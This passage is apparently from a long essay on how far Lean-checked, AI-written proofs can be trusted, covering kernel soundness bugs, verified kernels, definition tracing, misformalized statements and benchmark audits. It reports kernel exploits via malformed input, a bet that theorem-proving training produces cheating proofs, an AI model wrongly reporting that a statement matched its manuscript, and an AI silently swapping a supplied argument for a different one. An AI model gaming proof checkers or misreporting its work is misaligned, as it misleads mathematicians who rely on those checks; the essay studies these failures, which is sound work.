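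De Moura's defence of proof terms concerns a different danger, that an attacker could send the kernel a malformed declaration. After the Collatz episode, some people suggested restricting metaprogramming to prevent this. He called the idea misguided because an attacker can also bypass the elaborator by writing Lean's compiled files directly or modifying memory. The kernel has to reject bad declarations without help, in its own process. A proof term makes this possible because it contains the whole proof and can be handed to that process. In an LCF-style system, by contrast, the code that built a theorem normally runs in the same process as the kernel that certifies it.

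Paulson's design leaves fewer places for a kernel's programmers to make mistakes, which matters most to someone writing their own proofs. De Moura's design suits a reader who has received a file from an AI system or a stranger. A system can have both a tiny kernel and exportable proofs, and the work on simpler kernels for Lean is heading in that direction.

### Kernels that come with a proof

Breitner thought the real fix was a checker with a proof of its own correctness. Carneiro's lean4lean was the existing attempt at one, but in August its consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, which is where the Collatz bug was. De Moura expected that trying to finish this part would have exposed the bug, since the proof could not have been completed. In October he hoped the work would be finished within a few months.

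By then another project, con-leche, had already done this. Con-leche is a kernel written in Lean. Claude wrote both the program and the proof that it is consistent, under Breitner's heavy supervision. As de Moura explains, "consistent" means that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model interprets each type as a set and each term as an element of the set for its type. The set for False is empty, so no term can be a proof of False in an environment that has a model. Con-leche can therefore never accept an environment that contains a proof of False.

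This rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, which account for most of the table above. It still leaves several things to assume.

The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so a proof written in Lean had to assume something of the kind. This adds little to what users must trust, because anyone who relies on Lean has already accepted a comparable assumption, given the link between Lean's logic and set theory that Bresolin and Mamino describe.

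Lean's official kernel checked the proof of con-leche's consistency. This looks circular, because doubts about that kernel were the reason for writing con-leche, and a bug in the kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. That is unlikely to have happened by accident, since the exploits of 2026 required deliberately malformed input. Other kernels can also check the proof, and one of them, nanoda, accepts the export of con-leche in the Arena's test files.

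The compiler and the runtime also have to be trusted. Con-leche's proof is about its source code, but people run a compiled program on top of Lean's runtime, and the counter overflow was a bug in that layer. The layer also includes third-party software such as GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on very large numbers. Since September, Lean's build has rejected older versions of GMP because bugs in them could make Lean produce unsound results in corner cases.

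Breitner addressed this last problem with con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche that he made using AI. He used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation is faithful to con-leche's checking algorithm. The two kernels share an algorithm but use different compilers and runtimes. A false proof could get past both only if it exploited one fault in Lean's compiler or runtime and another in Rust's, or if one of the shared assumptions were wrong. This makes the two kernels independent in a better way than two unverified checkers, because a matching pair of bugs would have to be in the layers below the algorithm.

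Both kernels are safer partly because they decline inputs they don't support. In the Arena, each rejected 94 of the 97 invalid proofs and declined the other three. Each also declined six of the 150 valid proofs, all of which the official kernel accepted. Declining is inconvenient but harmless. In November, when Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people rushing to check it turned to con-leche.

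### Accidents and attacks

A Lean check still tells us a lot about a proof that nobody designed to deceive. Xena mentions the opposite reaction to the soundness bug, that a check "doesn’t tell us much at all", but all three of the September exploits needed deliberately constructed input, and the Lean developers say such bugs don't matter to people who only process their own code. More directly, Con-leche has checked all of Mathlib, so if its assumptions hold, none of Mathlib's theorems depends on a kernel bug that could have produced a contradiction. Premise 1 therefore holds very well here.

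Lean's official kernel alone has not been reliable against hostile proofs. For part of the summer of 2026, a capable person with a good AI model could get it to accept anything. However, Breitner wrote in December that he had yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

A proof can also pass the kernel without convincing people. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a $256 bet by Max, who works in formal methods and cybersecurity. Max bet that within a year a flawed AI-generated Lean proof would pass the standard check for suspect proofs, attract at least two experienced Lean programmers on the community's forum, and survive at least 48 hours before anyone found the flaw. The flaw could be an exploit or a subtly wrong statement. Max argued that AI companies train models on theorem proving, that such training regularly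 produces cheating, and that nobody can promise to catch every clever hack.

Thomas, who writes metaprograms for Lean at the Mathlib Initiative, bet against. He too expects more soundness bugs, and expects some AI to exploit them. But he thinks exploits are brittle. Lean's elaborator rejects the malformed declaration from the Collatz file if someone writes it out as ordinary source code, and anyone can automate that test for every declaration in a proof. The exported proof is also a data file, so investigators can examine it without running the attacker's code.

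Thomas's case is convincing for a proof the size of Kumar's, but he is more worried about an exploit, large or small, inside an enormous development. Developments of that size are becoming common. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines, about four times the length of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. He says that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to developments this large, and that checking them will require more compact export formats and checkers that can work incrementally. So we can safely stop counting the kernel among the things that must be trusted once several up-to-date checkers, including a verified one, have checked a proof, but this is still hard to arrange for the largest AI-written developments.

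## Definitions and libraries: which parts have to be believed

A Lean proof of any size draws on a library, but a reader doesn't have to trust the library's lemmas, as Pollack's advice to skip them implies. People often assume otherwise. The kernel has already checked the lemmas, and a later proof can use each one only as formally stated. If a lemma called `goldbach` states only that 4 = 2 + 2, a proof that cites it gains only that fact, and the kernel rejects the proof if it needs anything more from the lemma.

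Wrong definitions are harmless too, as long as they appear only inside the proof. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses two advanced objects from number theory, modular forms and Galois representations, but the statement of the theorem mentions neither. If the agents had defined modular forms wrongly, part of the proof would be about a useless object, but the theorem would still follow. The error would matter only to anyone reusing the intermediate theorems about modular forms.

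The definitions behind the final statement have to be right. In *definitions are not proved*, a forum thread rzeta0 started in 2024, Daniel Weber gave an extreme example that defines a proposition named `GoldbachConjecture` as 1 + 1 = 2 and then proves it in one step. The kernel cannot detect that the definition is wrong, because a definition only names an expression and makes no claim.

### Tracing what a statement depends on

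A reader therefore needs a list of everything that can affect what the final statement means. Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, describe a tool that computes one. It treats a theorem as a statement plus a proof, and a definition as a signature (its type, such as ℕ → ℕ) plus a body. The procedure is:

1. Put the final theorem on the list.
2. For each theorem on the list, add everything its statement mentions, and ignore its proof.
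3. For each definition on the list, add everything its signature or body mentions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new turns up, then add the axioms.

Axioms need their own step because a proof can use one that the statement never mentions.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MechAlign*, use nearly the same rule. Let Dep(d) be the set of declarations that d refers to outside proofs. Then for a statement S,

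C₀ = Dep(S), and Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ together with Dep(d) for every d in Cₖ

and the dependency set of S is the union of all the Cₖ. Their version also follows the constructors of inductive types and structures, because an author can put conditions there. Lean's type of rational numbers, for example, includes the condition that the denominator is not zero.

A definition that relies on a theorem doesn't make step 2 risky. If an author defines an object as "the one whose existence theorem T guarantees", the object doesn't depend on how somebody proved T, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal.

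Tracing has to start from the elaborated statement because the source text doesn't show everything that determines its meaning. Notation is shorthand for a function. A coercion is a conversion that Lean inserts silently, such as from natural numbers to real numbers. An instance is the record that gives the elaborator the meaning of a symbol such as + or ≤. An author can change any of these elsewhere in a project without editing the final statement. In *Checking large AI generated projects*, Rute (2025) listed altered notation and coercions, along with misleading display, as reasons an AI-written theorem may not mean what it seems to. Rute suggested copying the traced declarations into a small template project, inspecting that project by hand, and using software to compare it with the full one.

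How much reading this saves depends on whether a project is mostly proofs or mostly definitions. The counts below come from Yanahama and Sannai and exclude Mathlib and Lean's standard library.

| Theorem | Declarations reached if proofs count | Declarations reached if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 1,963 | 5 |
| A construction of Brownian motion | 227 | 14 |
| Wick's theorem in quantum field theory | 196 | 94 |
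| A result about a digital signature scheme | 9 | 8 |

These figures count declarations, and nobody has measured how long people take to review them. For the mathematics that AI systems now produce, the lists are usually short. Shen and colleagues traced 201 main results from OpenAI's October release and found that each statement depended on a median of 17 project declarations, although the longest list had 1,041.

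One of those results is that a certain two-dimensional shape exists, built from finitely many triangles and with unusual geometric properties. In Lean the whole theorem reads `theorem main : MainStatement`, which doesn't show what was proved. Tracing cut the 4,550 declarations in the project's imported files to 24. Reading those 24 showed that neither the definition of the shape nor any of the conditions on it requires two dimensions, so the formal theorem is weaker than the one in the manuscript. OpenAI had disclosed the omission in its notes, but when Shen and colleagues gave OpenAI's Astra model access to the full project, it concentrated on details of the proof and reported that the statement matched the manuscript.

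### Subtraction that stops at zero

A complete list of definitions is only useful to someone who knows how the definitions behave. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another has to return a natural number, so 2 − 3 is defined as 0 rather than −1. Division of natural numbers rounds down, so 3/2 is 1. Dividing by zero is defined to give 0, for both natural and real numbers.

These conventions can't make a proof go wrong, because the library's lemmas carry the conditions they need. The lemma that (a − b) + b = a, for example, requires b ≤ a. But they can change what a statement says. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A faithful version for even n from 6 up says that there are odd primes p and q with

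p + q = n

Karazoupis replaced this equation with

(p + q) − n = 0

In school arithmetic, p + q = n and p + q − n = 0 are equivalent. For Lean's natural numbers, a − b = 0 holds exactly when a ≤ b, so the second version requires only that two odd primes have a sum of *at most* n. The primes p = q = 3 satisfy that for every n from 6 up. When n is 20, Lean computes 6 − 20 = 0, so the condition holds even though 3 + 3 is not 20. All six kernel checks in the experiment accepted the proof. Karazoupis then tested the pair 3 and 3 on 999,998 even numbers using ordinary integer arithmetic, and the sum was correct only for 6.

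Swapping the two sides wouldn't help. The equation n − (p + q) = 0 means that the sum is at least n, so any two large enough primes satisfy it.

The definitions in this example are all correct. Karazoupis used Lean's standard subtraction and the standard notion of a prime, and a dependency trace would list both as ordinary library items. If p, q and n were integers, the same line would state the conjecture faithfully, because the elaborator would interpret the minus sign as integer subtraction. Yanahama and Sannai give a simpler case. An AI system that formalizes "3/2 = 1.5" without a type annotation can produce the natural-number statement 3/2 = 1, which Lean will prove.

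Division by zero can make a claim empty in much the same way. A theorem that f(n)/g(n) tends to 0 holds automatically if g(n) is always 0.

*Some Junk Theorems in Lean* collects strange theorems that result from the way Lean encodes mathematical objects. One verified theorem states that the third coordinate of a particular rational number is a bijection, a perfect one-to-one matching. Lean stores a rational number as a numerator, a denominator d, a proof that d ≠ 0, and a proof that the fraction is in lowest terms. The third coordinate is therefore the proof that d ≠ 0, which Lean treats as a function from proofs of d = 0 to proofs of False. Neither proposition has any proofs, so the function is trivially a bijection between two empty collections. Such theorems are harmless unless a statement relies on one.

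### Statements that need thousands of lines

Goldbach's conjecture needs only definitions that every Lean user knows. Some theorems need very many definitions that hardly anyone has looked at, and Xena describes two such theorems.

The first is the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite groups, roughly as primes are for whole numbers. It says that every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of it. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines, a little over 2%, contain the definitions that the statement depends on. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't have yet. As of mid-November, Xena's author had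 not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

The second is the Hodge conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry. A formal statement proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib lacks some of the concepts needed to state the conjecture.

A small team could read 5,600 lines, though it would be a lot of work. Nobody seriously proposes reading everything. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) accompanies a project of 1,945,081 lines, and says that inspecting every line is neither a realistic nor a meaningful test of whether to accept it. Its authors instead take responsibility for the definitions, hypotheses and conventions.

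### How a definition earns belief

The Liquid Tensor Experiment made this problem well known among Lean users. Peter Scholze had challenged them to formalize a theorem saying that certain groups, written Ext, are all zero. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* points out that the team could have defined Ext to be 0, which would have made the theorem meaningless. Johan Commelin, who worked on the project, warned in a 2022 talk that definitions can make a proof trivial "through malice or accident", in the words of *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023).

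A wrong definition is usually too narrow or too broad, and which error matters depends on the theorem. If a theorem is about *every* object of some kind, a definition that is too narrow weakens it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions a formalization in kinetic theory, which studies gases and similar systems, where a class of test functions contained only the zero function. This made a claim about all test functions trivially true, and Lean accepted it. A human reviewer later noticed the problem. If a theorem says that some object *exists*, a definition that is too broad weakens it, as with the shape that did not have to be two-dimensional.

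Expert review is the first reason to believe most definitions. Mathlib's reviewers check every addition, and both tracing tools above stop at Mathlib, treating it as trusted. _Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE_ (2026) reports a more cautious approach, in which the team and a coauthor of the original mathematical paper audited the main theorem's definitions all the way down to Lean's primitives.

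Reviewers do miss things, and one documented error in Mathlib is a good example of what they miss. It concerned the surreal numbers, a system invented by John Conway that includes infinite numbers. Each surreal number has the form {L | R}, and is roughly the simplest number above everything in L and below everything in R, so 1/2 is {0 | 1}. Conway's formula for 1/x builds up a list of lower bounds for the answer, starting with 0. If r is a member of R, each lower bound y gives another one:

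(1 + (r − x)y) / r

For x = 1/2 and r = 1, this produces 0, 1, 3/2, 7/4 and so on, and the simplest number above all of them is 2, the correct inverse. Mathlib's definition first removed the non-positive numbers from L, as the method requires. *Surreal inverse formula in mathlib4 is incorrect* (Hwa, 2024) reported that the definition then used the trimmed number as x in the formula. Trimming 1/2 = {0 | 1} leaves { | 1}, which is 0. With x = 0, the lower bounds become 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the inverse of 1/2 came out as an infinite number.

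The formula looked right, and the definition gives correct inverses for 1 and 2, so a few spot checks could easily have missed the error. Hwa found it by trying to prove that a number multiplied by its inverse is 1, a basic lemma that nobody had proved before. Another contributor then recommended accepting a corrected definition only with this proof, in case the definition contained other mistakes.

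Basic lemmas are therefore a good test of a definition, and using them takes little effort now that AI systems can prove them. The reader has to understand what each lemma says but doesn't need to trust its proof. Rute proposed building a library of such tests for Mathlib's own definitions. But in the kinetic theory case, lemmas of the form "every test function has property P" would all have passed, because the only function in the class was the zero function, which has nearly every property. Trying to construct a nonzero example exposes that error immediately, because none exists.

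A non-example, something that should fail to qualify, can show that a definition is too broad. Mathlib's old definition of a manifold, a space that looks like ordinary flat space close up, required only the properties that Mathlib's theorems had needed so far. Rothgang (2025), in *Fixing the definition of models with corners*, called part of it "wrong, in the sense of being too general". The Koch snowflake, whose edge is a fractal, is a non-example that counted as a smooth manifold under this definition. A complex manifold, which has complex-number coordinates, also did not have to be a real manifold, though in ordinary mathematics it always is one.

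Everything that Mathlib had proved about all manifolds remained true, because the proofs covered the strange cases too. The danger was to existence claims, since someone could have "disproved" a conjecture about manifolds using a counterexample that no geometer would recognise as a manifold. Mathlib's maintainers answered that they would never have accepted such a result, but that is more a reason to trust the maintainers than the definition. A test for the snowflake would have exposed the problem, if anyone had thought to write one. The developers later added a convexity condition, knowing that it might exclude some legitimate complex manifolds with boundary. Rothgang described the new definition as imperfect but better than the old one.

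We can't infer the overall error rate from two errors in a library of over 100,000 definitions. But in both cases, people noticed the fault when they tried to do something new with the definition. That supports Rute's advice to trace definitions back to ones that many people have used and proved many theorems about. Stopping at Mathlib is reasonable for prime numbers but riskier for a concept that appears in only a handful of files.

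Reviewers can also fail to notice that a definition is missing. Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, had AI agents formalize a textbook and then audited the result. One textbook definition introduces three related quantities, but the agents had defined only one. Testing that one would not have revealed that the other two were missing. The audit's AI judge also rejected some correct work. Two of the researchers rechecked a sample of 20 verdicts and found that it had rejected two faithful formalizations because it misunderstood standard Mathlib conventions.

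A proof that two definitions are equivalent is stronger evidence than a list of lemmas if there are good independent reasons to trust the second definition. The Liquid Tensor team proved that Lean's real numbers form an ordered field in which every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least one, and that any other such field matches the reals in exactly one way. Mathematicians have long characterised the reals this way, so a wrong definition would have been unlikely to pass this test. Without such independent support, equivalence is weak evidence, because both definitions can be wrong. For example, the conditions (p + q) − n = 0 and p + q ≤ n are provably equivalent in Lean, but neither correctly expresses the condition in Goldbach's conjecture.

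The remaining evidence is that someone has proved a hard theorem about the definitions. According to Xena, this is by far the strongest reason to believe that Axiom's statement of the classification is correct. Such a proof is good at ruling out some errors. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gives an earlier Lean statement of the theorem, without a proof. It says that any finite simple group is of one of the listed kinds, and it defines most of the sporadic groups by generators and the equations they satisfy. A typo in one equation would probably define a different group. The real sporadic group would then be missing from the list, making the statement false and impossible to prove.

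An error that makes the list too long has the opposite effect. If someone defined "sporadic" so loosely that it covered every simple group outside the infinite families, the theorem would be easy to prove but would have almost no content. Adding an extra group to the list would not affect the proof.

This kind of evidence also depends on already knowing that the theorem is true. Mathematicians had a human proof of the classification long before Axiom's, so they expected the right definitions to lead to a proof. When an AI system produces a proof of an open conjecture, the cause may be a breakthrough or a bad definition, and the kernel would accept the proof in either case. For a statement like that of the Hodge conjecture, people would do better to test the 10,000 lines before anyone claims a proof.

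## From the intended claim to the formal statement

Correct definitions do not guarantee a correct statement, because someone still has to combine them to express the intended claim. A formal statement that does not match the claim is a misformalization. The harm it does depends mainly on whether it is stronger or weaker than the claim.

### Too strong, too weak and vacuous

If a formalizer forgets a hypothesis, the formal theorem covers more cases than the intended one, so it is stronger. For example, one competition problem takes 997 points in a plane, joins every two of them by a segment and colours each segment's midpoint red. The task is to show that there are at least 1,991 red points. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an early Lean version that did not require the points to be different. All 997 could then be the same point, with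 a single red midpoint, so the formal theorem is false and nobody can prove it.

If a formalizer adds a hypothesis or drops part of the conclusion, the theorem becomes weaker. One problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad is to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality holds. Several Lean versions contain only the inequality, so a prover can be counted as solving the problem without determining when equality holds.

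A vacuous statement is the extreme case of a weak one. Another competition problem concerns an infinite word with minimal period N, meaning that the word repeats every N letters and no smaller number works. The Lean version requires that no N′ < N be a period. But 0 is less than N, and shifting a word by 0 letters never changes it, so no word meets the requirement and the theorem is true whatever its conclusion. A number theory problem in the same audit has a similar fault. It assumes that the sum of a_d over all divisors d of n is 2ⁿ for every positive n, but the Lean version also includes n = 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1, and no sequence satisfies the assumption.

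It can take some mathematics to tell whether a mismatch matters. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a textbook exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V. The exercise is to show that V has a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T and whose image under T is the whole range of T. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". They call that hypothesis essential, but the theorem holds without it. Given the axiom of choice, which Lean has, every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and any complement of the null space works as U. The formal theorem is therefore true and more general than the exercise, so a proof of it also proves the exercise.

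### Where the mistake enters

Google DeepMind and its collaborators maintain a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open conjectures. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about the collection, sorts misformalizations into three levels by how much the formalizer is at fault.

At the *translation* level, the informal text is accurate and explicit, but the formalizer translates it incorrectly. One definition in the collection was meant to cover polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. It required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every i, and those above its degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition, not even x + 1. The corrected definition requires odd coefficients only for i up to the degree.

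At the *underspecified* level, the text is accurate but leaves something for the reader to fill in. In his list of open problems, the mathematician Ben Green asks whether any two subsets A and B of {1, …, N}, each with at least N^0.49 members, must have a composite sum a + b, with a from A and b from B. The first Lean version covered every N ≥ 1. For N = 1, both sets can be {1}, and their only sum is 2, a prime, so the answer is trivially no. Green meant large N, as a specialist would have assumed, and the corrected version includes that condition.

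At the *source* level, the text itself does not express what its author wanted. Problem 728 on a website of Paul Erdős's problems concerns whole numbers a, b and n such that

a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!

where a and b are both greater than εn, and a + b exceeds n by more than C log n. Taken literally, the problem is easy. If a = b = n, both products equal n! n!, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than C log n once n is large enough. This works for every ε below 1. The interesting case is an excess that is itself of the order of log n, so the corrected version adds an upper bound of C′ log n and considers only small ε. A perfect translation of the original text would have been a faithful copy of the wrong problem.

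A Lean expert who does not know the subject can usually repair a translation error, but will find the other two levels harder. The collection's maintainers have fixed 291 misformalizations so far:

| Level | Kind of mistake | Cases fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misreading Lean's syntax | 9 |
| Translation | Misjudging how Lean represents an object or operation | 103 |
| Translation | Misrepresenting the text, for example with a missing hypothesis | 140 |
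| Underspecified | Unstated convention | 23 |
| Source | Error introduced as others repeated the problem | 15 |
| Source | Mathematical error in the original | 1 |

Translation errors make up 87% of the errors people noticed, but they are easier to notice than source errors. A reader can find a translation error by carefully comparing the two texts, while finding a source error requires knowing what the author should have written.

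The collection also provides a rough error rate. Its maintainers randomly sampled 100 of the statements not marked as open, a mixture of solved research problems, textbook results and simple tests. Human reviewers check everything that enters the collection, but a later audit of this sample found 14 unfaithful statements, which the maintainers treat as a minimum. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak.

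The argument that most remaining doubt lies outside the kernel depends on errors like these being common, and at 14% they are. But the three weak statements matter most to someone deciding whether to believe an accepted proof, because the unprovable ones will never have a valid proof.

### Why 4,833 findings are not 4,833 errors

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for errors on a much larger scale, in five sets of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers. Several sets have more than one version, so the search covered 13 versions, with 10,318 problems in all.

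The checkers are Lean programs. Some look for risky patterns in each statement, such as a division whose divisor might be zero or a subtraction of natural numbers that might be truncated to zero. When one of these checkers finds such a pattern, it tries to prove automatically that the hypotheses exclude the dangerous case, and it reports a finding only if that attempt fails. Others look for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses, and axioms.

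The search produced 4,833 findings. A machine could certify the fault in 398 of them, for example with a counterexample. The rest are warnings, including 1,518 about division by zero and 796 about subtraction.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn against dividing 4,833 by 10,318 and concluding that nearly half of all benchmark problems are faulty, partly because the benchmark versions overlap. Two versions of miniF2F, a popular set of competition problems, contain exactly the same formal statements sorted into different groups, and each contributes the same 74 findings. A single statement can also trigger several checkers, and a warning means only that a simple automatic proof failed. When an AI model reread the warnings for one benchmark, ProverBench, it dismissed 35% of them as false alarms.

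Half of the 398 certified findings appear to come from ProverBench, where 199 findings concern declared axioms. A declared axiom is a serious fault in a test, because a prover can cite it instead of proving anything, but it doesn't show that the statement is unfaithful. FormalMath, the largest of the five sets, gives a more useful figure, with 141 certified findings in 5,560 problems. At most about 2.5% of its statements therefore have a fault that these checkers could certify.

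The true share of unfaithful statements may be much higher, since a pattern search can't detect a missing hypothesis or the omission of half a question. So the audit gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the overall error rate. But it shows that faulty statements are common in material that AI developers treat as reliable.

These faults also make test scores too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Scores fell, however, when the researchers tested provers on a version of another benchmark, ProofNet, in which people had repaired statements that were too weak.

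### Specifications for programs

For programs, the informal claim is usually an English description of what the program should do, and the formal statement is a specification. CLEVER is a set of 161 small programming tasks, each with an English description and a reference specification written by a person. An AI system reads only the description and writes its own specification. It then has to prove in Lean that a program satisfies the new specification exactly when it satisfies the reference, which is meant to prevent a wrong specification from passing.

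In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, on CLEVER. If an agent could not prove the two specifications equivalent, they allowed it to argue that one contradicted the description or that both were reasonable readings of it.

Based on the agents' reports, 80 of the 161 references were judged wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed each verdict and accepted them all.

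In 48 of the 80 cases, the reference contained a familiar kind of Lean mistake. The most common, in 15 tasks, was writing "and" instead of "if … then". For example, a specification might need to say that, for every list, *if* the list is not empty *then* the program returns its largest element. With "and", it also requires every list to be non-empty, which is false, so no program can satisfy it. Another 12 tasks had problems with the order in which Lean groups symbols. A missing pair of brackets caused a similar error in Google DeepMind's collection. The intended claim was that the limit superior of f(n)/n is infinite, but the Lean text applied the limit superior to the claim "f(n)/n is infinite". The most common of the remaining errors in CLEVER, found in 21 references, was misreading the English description.

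The agents' own specifications had a different weakness. Claude rarely made mistakes in Lean, but it sometimes left out a requirement. In its first run, it judged its own specification to be at fault in 10 tasks. After it received some general guidelines, that number fell to two. These low figures rely on the agent's judgement of its own work, although the researchers inspected it.

In 13 tasks, no AI-written specification ever matched the reference specification, but nobody was at fault, because the English description allowed more than one sensible reading. Most of these disagreements were about which inputs the program has to handle.

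Trying to write and verify a program exposed a flawed specification only about half the time. Of the 81 tasks with a flawed reference or a flawed supporting definition, Claude noticed the problem in 44. In 34 others, it produced a program and a valid proof that the program met the flawed specification. It completed such a proof in 13 of the 17 tasks where the flaw weakened the specification, but in only 21 of the 64 with other flaws.

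Unlike CLEVER, *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) has no references to compare with. It starts from 7,413 property-based tests collected from public Python projects. In such a test, a programmer states a property, such as "the output is a sorted rearrangement of the input", and a tool checks it on many random inputs. An AI agent translated 2,623 of the tests into Lean, often in several ways, which gave 9,415 sets of specifications.

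Dougherty and colleagues compared each specification with its test using a score calculated from five components: the test's parameters, their types, how the test generates inputs, the assertions it makes, and the functions it depends on. The median score was 0.65 out of 1. The score measures structural similarity, and they state that a high score does not guarantee that the specification and the test have the same meaning.

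One of their examples shows how large the gap can be. The original program stores each alert under a reference, so a new alert with an old reference overwrites the earlier one, and a cancellation deletes the alert. The Lean version stores blank alerts in a list that only grows, and its theorem is that adding a list of alerts one by one gives back that list. The theorem is true, but the programmer tested a different property. The specification still scored 0.75, partly because the agent had not seen the code that stores the alerts. A specification gets full marks for dependencies whenever the software finds none, which happened for 40% of them. Missing information therefore raised the score, even though it makes a mistranslation more likely.

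Other specifications put almost no constraint on the program. When the agent could not work out a function's return type, it sometimes chose Unit, a Lean type with exactly one member. The theorem was then that the function returns that member, which is true of any function with this return type. Dougherty and colleagues filtered these specifications out. They kept and labelled the 41% of specifications that come with only a placeholder for the program, which gives Lean the function's type but not its behaviour.

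Some requirements can't be translated this way. The agent replaced databases, clocks and networks with unspecified Lean objects that have no assumed properties, so a test that a response arrives within 100 milliseconds cannot become a meaningful theorem about them.

### A true theorem and a wrong proof

When a paper comes with Lean code, readers may want to know whether the main theorem is true or whether the proof printed in the paper is right. The code can settle whether the theorem is true if the formal statement is faithful, but it often provides little evidence about whether the printed proof is right.

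Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* with a school-level theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x ≥ −1. They wrote a bad proof that factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors. The theorem was true and Lean had checked it, but the argument they had supplied was still wrong.

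An AI system whose only goal is a proof that Lean accepts has every reason to behave like this, because replacing a failed step serves that goal as well as translating it. Bastounis and colleagues looked for the same behavior in OpenAI's September 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. That work consists of a long paper and a Lean proof that solutions can blow up under a smooth outside force.

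Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code does not check the paper's proof, because some of its lemmas differ from the paper's. They do not claim that the proof is wrong, and nobody in this dispute questions the formal theorem. OpenAI took the theorem's statement from Google DeepMind's collection, which included it before the proof existed. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI changed only technical details such as notation and imported libraries.

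Lemma 8.6 of the paper, one of the two detailed examples, concerns a smooth function F on a two-dimensional torus and the function N⁻¹F obtained by undoing a certain derivative, N. The paper claims that bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of F give bounds on the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F. The corresponding Lean lemma is weaker because it needs bounds on the first m + 5 derivatives of F.

Lean did not check the paper's version, but it looks right, and a reader can check it by hand. F is a sum of waves, each labelled by a pair k of whole numbers. Undoing N can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by at most about (1 + |k|)ᵐ. Bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F limit the wave's size to at most about (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Multiplying the three gives (1 + |k|)⁻³, and the sum of this over all pairs k is finite, because in two dimensions any power beyond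 2 is enough. The Lean proof used the power 4 instead, which requires bounds on one more derivative of F.

The other example would take a reader longer. While proving that certain solutions are unique, the paper bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large ball, using a single measure of the velocity's size. The Lean version proves a different bound, which also involves the velocity's rate of change, by a different argument. Neither bound obviously implies the other.

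Readers who only want to know whether blow-up can happen needn't worry about this. It matters to mathematicians who want to learn the method or cite one of the paper's lemmas, because the Lean check does not extend to those. Bastounis and colleagues do not say how many lemmas match the Lean proof, but they conclude that such papers need ordinary peer review. That seems right, although a Lean proof that follows the paper closely in most places would still count in the paper's favour.

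Sometimes the Lean code does not even state the main theorem. Of the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 came with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the main result, as Xena points out. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code proved the conjecture. It released the code to accompany the papers, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" in a list may well assume that the code covers the main result.

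### A theorem about ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system could ever translate mathematics with perfect reliability. Their argument concerns a hidden assumption. Suppose a textbook lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, x_k, and calls the e-th one p_e. For some particular e, the author defines

n_e = the least n for which p_e(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution x₁, …, x_k in natural numbers

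r_e = 1/(n_e + 1)

and remarks that (r_e + 1)² = r_e² + 2r_e + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n_e exists. If every n has a solution, there is no least n without one, and r_e is not a number. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must then refuse to translate the remark.

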